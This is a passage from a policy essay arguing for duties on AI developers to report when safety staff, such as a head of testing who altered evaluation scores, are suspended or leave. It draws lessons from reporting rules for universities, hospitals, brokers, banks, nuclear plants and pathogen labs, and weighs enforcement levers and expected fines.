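Surveys of harassment aren't a better yardstick for the 16 notices, because much harassment never leads to a complaint and many of the people responsible don't lead an NSF project. *NSF Award Terms and Conditions to Prevent Harassment* (Adams, McCain and Lish, 2023) cites a National Academies report that more than half of female faculty and staff, and between 20 and 50 percent of female students, experience sexual harassment in academia. That implies far more cases than the 16 notices, but most of the difference could be cases the duty doesn't cover.

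At a 2019 meeting of an NSF advisory panel, Gregory Washington, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that a university might keep quiet about a researcher who brought in a lot of NSF money. "I'd be willing to bet that you're not hearing from everybody," he told the official in charge, as Mervis reported. Another panel member, Leah Jamieson of Purdue University, called the idea that any institution would treat its stars differently "frankly, repulsive."

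Better evidence came later from NSF OIG's *Review of NSF Award Recipient Compliance with NSF's Harassment Terms and Conditions* (2025), for which the accounting firm Sikich examined 100 institutions. NSF's inspector general had sorted the 952 recipients with more than $1 million in NSF funding into four equal groups by funding size and drawn 25 at random from each.

Eight of the 100 had reported a case to NSF since the duty began, but only three had complied fully. Another three missed the deadline of ten business days, and the other two reported only because of the review. All five that fell short were in the group with the most NSF funding, above $10.5 million each. That is consistent with Washington's suspicion, but big institutions also employ more researchers and so have more cases to mishandle.

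Because the sample was random, it gives a rough estimate for all 238 large recipients. If two in every 25 had an unreported case, about 19 of the 238 did, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 60. The estimate may also be too low, because Sikich tested only cases that eventually reached NSF and would have missed any institution that stayed silent even during the review.

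Some institutions may fail to report because they don't understand the rules, without meaning to hide anything. Washington also told NSF that many universities were still confused about when to report. Sikich found that 14 of the 69 institutions that passed NSF money on to partners had left the harassment terms out of at least one agreement, so some partners may not have known they had to report. NSF's own online form had no explicit question about why a researcher was on leave, although the grant term requires institutions to give the reason.

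Sikich judged that the eight institutions' notices contained enough detail, but it had to rely on NSF's civil rights office, which considered the notices too sensitive to show the reviewers. Nobody outside NSF has therefore compared a notice with the university's own file, which is the obvious way to check whether an employer left anything out.

NSF has also studied its term in other ways. NSF (2022) analysed what institutions' public websites said about harassment, and an NSF questionnaire asked whether an organization had ever had to send a notice and whether the number of incidents on NSF projects had changed. Websites and officials' impressions may show whether universities know about the rule, but they can't reveal a case that a university chose not to report.

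In 2022, Congress told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write guidelines under which institutions would, where practicable, report every decision to open a formal investigation into sexual harassment and the total number of investigations that found no misconduct. With these figures, an agency could notice a university that investigated often but never found misconduct. The guidelines appeared in January 2025 but did not explicitly include either requirement, according to *Sexual Harassment* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

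They didn't make agencies share reports with one another either, although Congress had asked for that too. A professor who lost an NSF grant could apply to another agency that knew nothing about it. GAO also found that no research agency had a policy of regularly reviewing whether its harassment rules worked. Four NSF grants for research on harassment might have produced better evidence, but they had ended early by May 2025.

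### Doctors and the 30-day threshold

American hospitals have had to report on doctors for much longer. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal register, opened in September 1990. A hospital must report a doctor if it suspends or restricts the doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of concerns about competence or conduct that could harm patients. It must also report a doctor who gives up that right while under investigation, or in return for not being investigated. A hospital must check the register before it lets a new doctor practise, and every two years after that.

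Hospitals have made little use of this system, although it is better in design than NSF's because it covers people who resign and warns the next employer without telling the public. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, calculated in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported a restriction on a doctor by the end of 2007, more than 17 years after the register opened. Hospitals had sent an average of about 650 such reports a year, while the government had expected 5,000.

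Those figures are old, and the share of hospitals that report nothing may have changed since. A small rural hospital with a handful of doctors may have had nothing to report, but it is hard to believe that this was true of almost half the country's hospitals for 17 years, especially as the register covers incompetence as well as misconduct.

The reporting threshold is part of the explanation. Public Citizen found that some hospitals kept restrictions to 30 days or less, which the law doesn't require them to report. Hospital officials might do this out of sympathy for a colleague or fear of a lawsuit, and could convince themselves that they had dealt with the problem.

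In 2012 a hospital in Plano, Texas, let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after operations that had left one patient dead and others badly injured. ProPublica reported in 2018 that the hospital did not have to report him to the register, because his departure was technically voluntary and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. He moved to a hospital in Dallas, where another patient died within weeks of his arrival. In 2017 a jury convicted him over an operation on a different patient there, and he received a life sentence.

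An AI law that required companies to report only leave longer than 30 days would likewise encourage them to keep suspensions short. A company could suspend its head of testing for four weeks, move them to another team, and have nothing to report. The illustrative clause on safety-related misconduct avoids this problem because it has no minimum period, but a company could still describe a removal from duties as an ordinary reorganization.

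### Brokers and vague reasons

The rules for American brokers make it harder to avoid filing. Whenever a registered broker leaves a firm, for any reason, the firm must send Form U5 to FINRA within 30 days and give the broker a copy. The firm can't avoid filing it by accepting a resignation or keeping a suspension short.

The firm can still choose how to describe a departure. On the form, it marks whether the broker left voluntarily, was allowed to resign or was dismissed, among other options. It has to explain a dismissal or a permitted resignation, but not a voluntary departure. Separate questions cover matters such as internal reviews for fraud and departures that followed certain allegations.

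In 2010 FINRA reminded firms that their answers must be detailed enough for a reasonable person to understand what had happened, presumably because firms had not been writing candid explanations. Firms have a reason to be vague, since a broker who loses a career over a specific accusation may sue, and many states protect firms less fully than New York does. If a firm writes only that it has "lost confidence" in a broker, the broker's lawyer has little to dispute, but the next firm also learns little about what happened.

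Even imperfect filings can be useful in large numbers. Egan and colleagues could measure repeat misconduct among financial advisers only because the industry had a register. A single vague form reveals little, but a regulator can see when the same person leaves three firms under similar wording, a pattern that none of the firms could easily see alone.

Brokers can also have parts of their record removed, a process called expungement. A broker may ask arbitrators to recommend deleting a customer's complaint because, for example, it was false or the broker was not involved. A court must then confirm the decision. Arbitrators can also recommend changing a firm's stated reason for a departure if they find it defamatory, which is valuable protection for a broker whose employer has lied.

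The weakness of the expungement process is that often nobody opposes the broker's request. A customer who has already settled has no reason to spend a day opposing it, and the firm may be happy to see the complaint disappear. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that brokers who had obtained an expungement were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had removed only baseless complaints, those brokers should have been no riskier than average.

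FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. When a broker makes such a request separately from the customer's own case, three specially qualified arbitrators must now agree unanimously, and state regulators can take part. An AI regulator that let people challenge reports would likewise need someone to defend the original report if the company lost interest in it. It could also keep a disputed entry and attach the outcome, which would clear an innocent person without erasing evidence of the dispute.

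### What a silent AI company would reveal

Compulsory reporting seems to work best on cases that the employer has already taken seriously. Once a university has disciplined a professor, or a brokerage firm has dismissed a broker, a duty to report makes the matter harder to conceal. The duty does much less to reveal complaints that nobody investigates or restrictions that fall just short of the reporting threshold, and it can't by itself ensure that the employer gives a candid explanation.

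The rules for brokers and doctors would be stronger combined. The law could require an AI company to report every departure from a short list of safety posts, as brokerage firms do for brokers, and to state whether it had an open inquiry into the person at the time, roughly as hospitals must when a doctor resigns. If the head of testing in the invented case left in the second month, the company would have to disclose the law firm's inquiry or lie on an official form. Most managers would find lying much harder than saying nothing. Because the form would also cover ordinary departures, appearing on it would carry less stigma.

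A regulator would still have trouble interpreting a lack of misconduct reports from a company. Suppose a developer had 40 people in covered posts, and they committed misconduct at the rate Egan and colleagues found among financial advisers, 0.6 percent a year. The developer would have about one case every four years, and a roughly even chance of having none in any three-year period. Three years without a report would therefore be almost equally consistent with good conduct and with concealment.

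The figures Congress wanted from universities would help here. Each year, a developer could report how many inquiries it had opened into possible tampering with safety tests and how many had ended with no finding, without naming anyone. If its engineers had sent the regulator five complaints about altered results and the company reported no inquiries, the regulator would have reason to ask the company about those complaints.

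## How a duty could be enforced despite secrecy and without a single funder

A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a case can ask about it in writing. How carefully the company answers will depend on what the regulator can do next. A research funder can stop paying, but nobody has quite that power over an AI company.

### What a funder holds over a university

Suppose a university suspends a professor and hides this from NSF to protect a $1 million grant. If NSF finds out, it can end the grant. The university probably has many other NSF grants at stake too, and its staff will apply for more next year, which NSF has no obligation to approve. The university also agreed to report suspensions when it took the money, so it can hardly call the requirement unfair. NIH likewise relies on institutions' hope of future funding to make them finish investigating researchers who leave.

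An AI company raises money from many investors who don't act together. Under OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, a nonprofit foundation was to own about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), alongside Microsoft and other outside investors. An investor who asked for personnel reports before putting in more money would risk getting a worse price or losing its place in the funding round, while the others would share the benefit without taking that risk. If the company refused, it could probably raise the money elsewhere.

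Microsoft comes closest to a funder's position, because it is both a large investor in OpenAI and a major supplier. Fortune (2025) reported a deal in which OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply them. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose a huge customer, and OpenAI could buy from other suppliers. Microsoft could still bargain for notice when senior safety staff leave, and it may have done so privately. But it would have little reason to pass the notice on, because bad news would reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI.

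### Regulators and government customers

A regulator can enforce a reporting duty without a company's consent, but only if a law creates that duty. Illinois' SB 315, which became law in July 2026, repeats California's list of critical safety incidents almost word for word, so it doesn't make leave or discipline a reportable incident either.

The state penalties are also small. California, New York and Illinois all cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois raises the cap to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a victim can't sue if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling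 to act.

SB 53 offers one way to make personnel reporting binding without a new law. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and Kodama and Chen point out that California can fine them if they don't. A company could promise in its framework to tell the state within ten days of suspending its head of testing, and the attorney general could enforce that promise. But the company could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

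The European AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, examine the model, and seek its restriction or withdrawal. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the company's only offence is a misleading answer to a formal request for information. In the invented case, the Office could ask who had altered the test scores, but only if it already suspected that somebody had and needed the answer to judge whether the company was complying with the AI Act.

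Any state duty might also be short-lived. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that, according to one sponsor's office, the federal package behind the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that happened, a state that had required personnel reports would probably lose them unless Congress included them in the federal law.

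Government customers can set their own terms in contracts. Some contracts with the US health department name key personnel and require the contractor to give 30 days' notice before moving one of them to other work. Companies that handle classified information must report adverse information about any employee with a security clearance, including anything that reflects badly on the person's integrity, even if the employee has since left. They must also report changes among their key managers.

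An AI company that does classified work may therefore already have to tell the government if a head of testing with a security clearance falsified results. The report would go to officials whose job is to protect secrets, and they might not see why it matters for a model sold to the public.

Buyers have limited power over the largest developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A $200 million contract equals only 0.5 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The department may also need the model as much as the company needs the contract.

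### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

For about a year, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI similar to a funder's. OpenAI's parent is a charity, and both supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

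The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" among them, without defining the phrase. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more specific. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

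- a change of control of the business;
- a change to the business's mission;
- a material weakening of the nonprofit's rights, including its sole right to appoint the business's directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

California must also receive advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt the release of a model. There is no set number of days for this notice.

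Neither set of terms requires OpenAI to report on staff. The memorandum names Zico Kolter as the committee's chair but doesn't require OpenAI to tell California if he resigns. Delaware might reasonably treat a new chair as a significant change in governance, but that phrase would be hard to apply to a head of testing going on leave.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed, and the company must supply "timely information about its operations" for those meetings. The office could ask about absences among senior safety staff at every meeting. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a vague answer, so the office might have to sue to establish what "timely information" includes.

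Telling the nonprofit's own committee would be quicker, since the committee can stop a release, but critics doubt that it would. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could strengthen these terms. In a settlement, the attorney general could ask to be notified whenever OpenAI suspends or replaces someone in charge of testing or security. This requirement would apply only to OpenAI. No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI in the same way, so the attorneys general have never had a similar chance to set terms for them.

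### Auditors in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate approved this text, so the enacted law should match it.

The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job and must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." An auditor could reasonably ask for a list of everyone who held a senior safety post that year and why any of them left. The company can restrict note-taking, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The auditor gives the report to the company, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The company may redact trade secrets and anything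 another law requires it to keep private, which could include facts about an employee.

The audit in Illinois's AI safety act covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, public reports and misleading statements, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the whole act. The audit therefore leaves out the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. If Illinois added a duty to report on personnel, it would need to put that duty within the audit's scope.

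The auditor's main weakness is that it will want next year's contract. SB 315 forbids the company to make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the prospect of repeat business still gives the company power over its auditor, much as it gives NSF power over a university.

US securities law partly addresses the same problem in financial audits. If an auditor tells a listed company's board about a serious illegal act and the board does nothing, the company must inform the SEC within one business day. If it doesn't, the auditor must. A similar rule for AI auditors would stop a company from hiding a bad report by changing auditors, though it would also make companies more guarded with their auditors.

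### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord commits the companies to four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both the team and the auditor.

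Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding." It also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers involves telling the government that the head of the internal team is under investigation. The board committee would presumably be told, but it could also keep the investigation secret.

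The accord could still help indirectly, because the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards. They could agree on a standard personnel notice and send it to their auditors. They would need to be careful about sending it to each other, because that could raise antitrust concerns. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued several technology companies, including Google and Apple, over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. A shared list of people rivals should be wary of hiring could draw similar scrutiny, and rightly so, since a company could use it to punish an employee for leaving.

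| Who could demand reports | Strongest sanction now | Developers covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, under AI laws | $1 million for a first violation | Frontier developers, mostly the large ones | The laws contain no personnel duty |
| European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model | Makers of the largest models sold in the EU | It has to know what to ask |
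| Attorneys general, under the 2025 terms | A lawsuit | OpenAI | No stated penalty |
| Government purchasers | Loss of contracts | Those that sell to the government | Contracts are a small share of revenue |
| Investors | Refusal of new money | Each investor's own companies | Other investors can replace them |
| Auditors under SB 315 | A critical report | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The company hires and pays them |
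| Signatories of the accord | Embarrassment | The six that signed | Entirely voluntary |

### Duties that come with a licence

Banks, nuclear plants and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens need official permission to operate, so they have as much reason to satisfy the authority that gives it as a university has to satisfy NSF, even though no grant is involved. Governments already require employers in these industries to report on individuals.

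| Rule | People covered | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Senior managers whom the regulators have approved | The person leaves the post | Seven business days |
| | | Expected report of a dismissal, a suspension or a resignation under investigation | As soon as practicable |
| US nuclear fitness-for-duty rules | Reactor operators, supervisors and staff of the drug and alcohol testing programme | A drug offence, a breach of the fitness policy, or drinking on duty | 24 hours, by telephone |
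| | Anyone | A deliberate act that casts doubt on the integrity of the testing programme | 24 hours, by telephone |
| US rules on dangerous pathogens | Anyone with approved access | The laboratory ends the person's access | Immediately, with the reasons |

The British regime resembles the proposed duty most closely. A bank can't normally appoint a chief executive or a head of compliance until the regulators have approved them. The bank itself must certify every year that a second group of staff, those who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers, are fit for their jobs. An AI company's head of testing would probably belong in the second group.

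Before a bank hires anyone for such a post, it must ask previous employers in the industry for a regulatory reference covering the past six years. Those employers must disclose any breaches of the conduct rules that led to discipline. If an old employer later discovers misconduct that it would have mentioned, it must find out who employs the person now and send a correction. Firms generally don't have to include allegations they haven't verified. Under a similar rule, an AI developer hiring a rival's head of testing would learn if that person had falsified results, but no one else would be told.

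On September 1, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, began applying its conduct rules to serious bullying, harassment and violence against colleagues at about 37,000 non-bank firms, according to the law firm CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*. Crowdfund Insider's *UK's Financial Conduct Authority Finalizes Non-Financial Misconduct Rules* (2025) reported that substantiated cases would be included in references, to stop what it called "rolling bad apples" from moving between firms.

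The FCA has therefore chosen something like the broad trigger for banks and brokers, but it was more cautious about unproven claims. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA issues final guidance on non-financial misconduct*, the FCA dropped a passage from the final text about reporting claims that a firm couldn't substantiate, but kept the existing duties to report matters that affect a senior manager's fitness.

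The nuclear rules deal best with resignation. A worker who fails a drug or alcohol test for the first time loses access to the plant for at least 14 days. If the worker resigns before the plant can withdraw access, the minimum is five years. A guilty worker therefore has a strong reason to stay and face the process. A similar rule would be harsh in an AI company, where the evidence is rarely as clear as a laboratory test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 executive order, so these terms may change.

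The pathogen rules require each laboratory to have an approved "responsible official." If that person leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately, and it may go on working with the pathogens only under another approved official. Under a comparable rule, if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer were suspended, the company would need an approved deputy before it could release a model whose release depended on the officer's decision.

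AI developers in the United States need no licence. The closest equivalent is a provision of SB 315, effective January 1, 2027, that forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The developer appears to need only to file the statement, not to have it approved, so no official would judge whether the company's managers were fit. But the state could require the statement to name the people in charge of testing and security, and to be updated within ten days of any change. A company that hid the suspension of one of those people would then be operating unlawfully, which is much more serious than filing a form late.

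A full licence would give a regulator more power than it needs for this purpose. It could delay useful models and protect large companies from new competitors that can't afford the process. It would also let the government decide who may run an AI company, and the government might use that power against its critics.

### How a company can keep a case hidden

A threat to withdraw a licence has no effect if the authority never learns of the breach. A company can hide a breach most easily when the few people who know about it have all promised to say nothing. The head of testing and the engineer who found the mismatch might both sign confidentiality agreements in return for severance pay. Legislators can void any contract term that stops a person from talking to the regulator, as California has done for safety staff. Britain also forbids financial firms from making agreements that limit what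 they can disclose in a regulatory reference. Some of the cost falls on people who want a quiet settlement, including victims, because a company will pay less for a promise of silence that it can't fully rely on.

Legal privilege is harder to remove, but the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it protects what an employee tells the company's lawyer, not the underlying facts. A reporting law could therefore require the company to state which scores changed, who had access and what it did to the person, without handing over the lawyers' report.

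Even so, a company might withhold information from the regulator for fear that it would help people who later sued the company. Congress addressed this concern for banks by letting them share privileged documents with their supervisors without losing the privilege. The same protection for AI companies would produce fuller reports, but it would also keep useful evidence from people harmed by their models.

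A careful company may also avoid writing anything down. Its lawyers can report orally, and its managers can reach a conclusion without calling it a finding. The best remedy is probably to require a dated, written reason whenever someone in a covered post loses access to testing or security systems. Those systems normally record when an administrator disables an account, so an auditor could compare the records with the company's reports in an afternoon. The requirement would produce some false alarms, such as when someone changes jobs or goes on parental leave. It would also create documents that might later be used in court against the company or the employee.

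Negotiated resignations are easier to detect, because somebody has to take over the work. A compulsory form for every departure from a safety post, like the one for brokers, would stop a company from hiding a case through a negotiated resignation, but the company might still drop its inquiry. A law could require it to finish the inquiry within, say, 90 days. The company would then have to pay for an investigation it no longer wants, and the accused would have to either defend themselves at their own expense or let the company decide without them.

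The most serious obstacle is that the employer is the only investigator. An AI regulator that, like NIH, couldn't investigate for itself might receive a report that was prompt and detailed but false. The FCA can instead require a firm to pay for an outside expert, approved or chosen by the FCA, to examine a particular problem. An AI regulator could do the same when a report conflicted with what engineers had told it. It could also pick a few covered posts at random each year and have an expert read the files on anyone who had left those posts.

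Such an expert would see trade secrets and the private records of people who had done nothing wrong, and a good one would be expensive. The company would pay the fee, but the regulator would still need staff who could judge the expert's work. A legislature that won't pay for those staff would do better to keep the duty very narrow.

### What concealment would cost: a hypothetical case

These remedies make a regulator more likely to discover a hidden case. Whether that is enough to change a company's behaviour depends on the size of the fine.

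In a hypothetical case, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue suspends its head of testing over altered scores and hides the suspension from the regulator. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to report such a suspension, so the example assumes that lawmakers have added this duty to both laws and kept the present maximum penalties. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine.

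Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which this company earns in about 13 minutes. Under the AI Act, it is 3 percent of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the company hid the suspension for 180 days, the maximum under that draft would be $180 million.

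| Chance of detection | SB 53: $1 million | June draft: $180 million | EU: $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $9 million | $60 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $36 million | $240 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $90 million | $600 million |

Suppose that reporting the suspension would cost the company $100 million, perhaps because a large customer would wait for new tests. Under SB 53's cap, a company that cared only about money would hide the suspension even if it were certain to be caught. Under the June draft, it would report if it thought the chance of detection was above 56 percent. Under the EU's maximum, a chance of about 8 percent would be enough.

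Better detection therefore achieves very little under a fixed cap. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent adds $450,000 to the expected fine under SB 53, compared with $540 million under the EU's maximum. Counting several violations would make little difference, since even ten would cost only $10 million.

The EU figures are too high for a realistic case. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing notice. If it fined the company 0.1 percent of turnover, or $40 million, a 20 percent chance of detection would make the expected fine $8 million, far less than the company would save by staying silent. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the embarrassment of being caught, which might well worry the company more than any fine.

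For a stronger deterrent, a federal rule could require a senior officer to sign a statement every three months that the company had reported every suspension and departure from the listed posts. This would make one person answerable, because under US law anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. A signed lie is also easier to prosecute than a failure to send a form. Some honest officers would report trivial matters to be safe, and a few might refuse the job. But an officer willing to let the company risk $1 million might be much less willing to risk prison.
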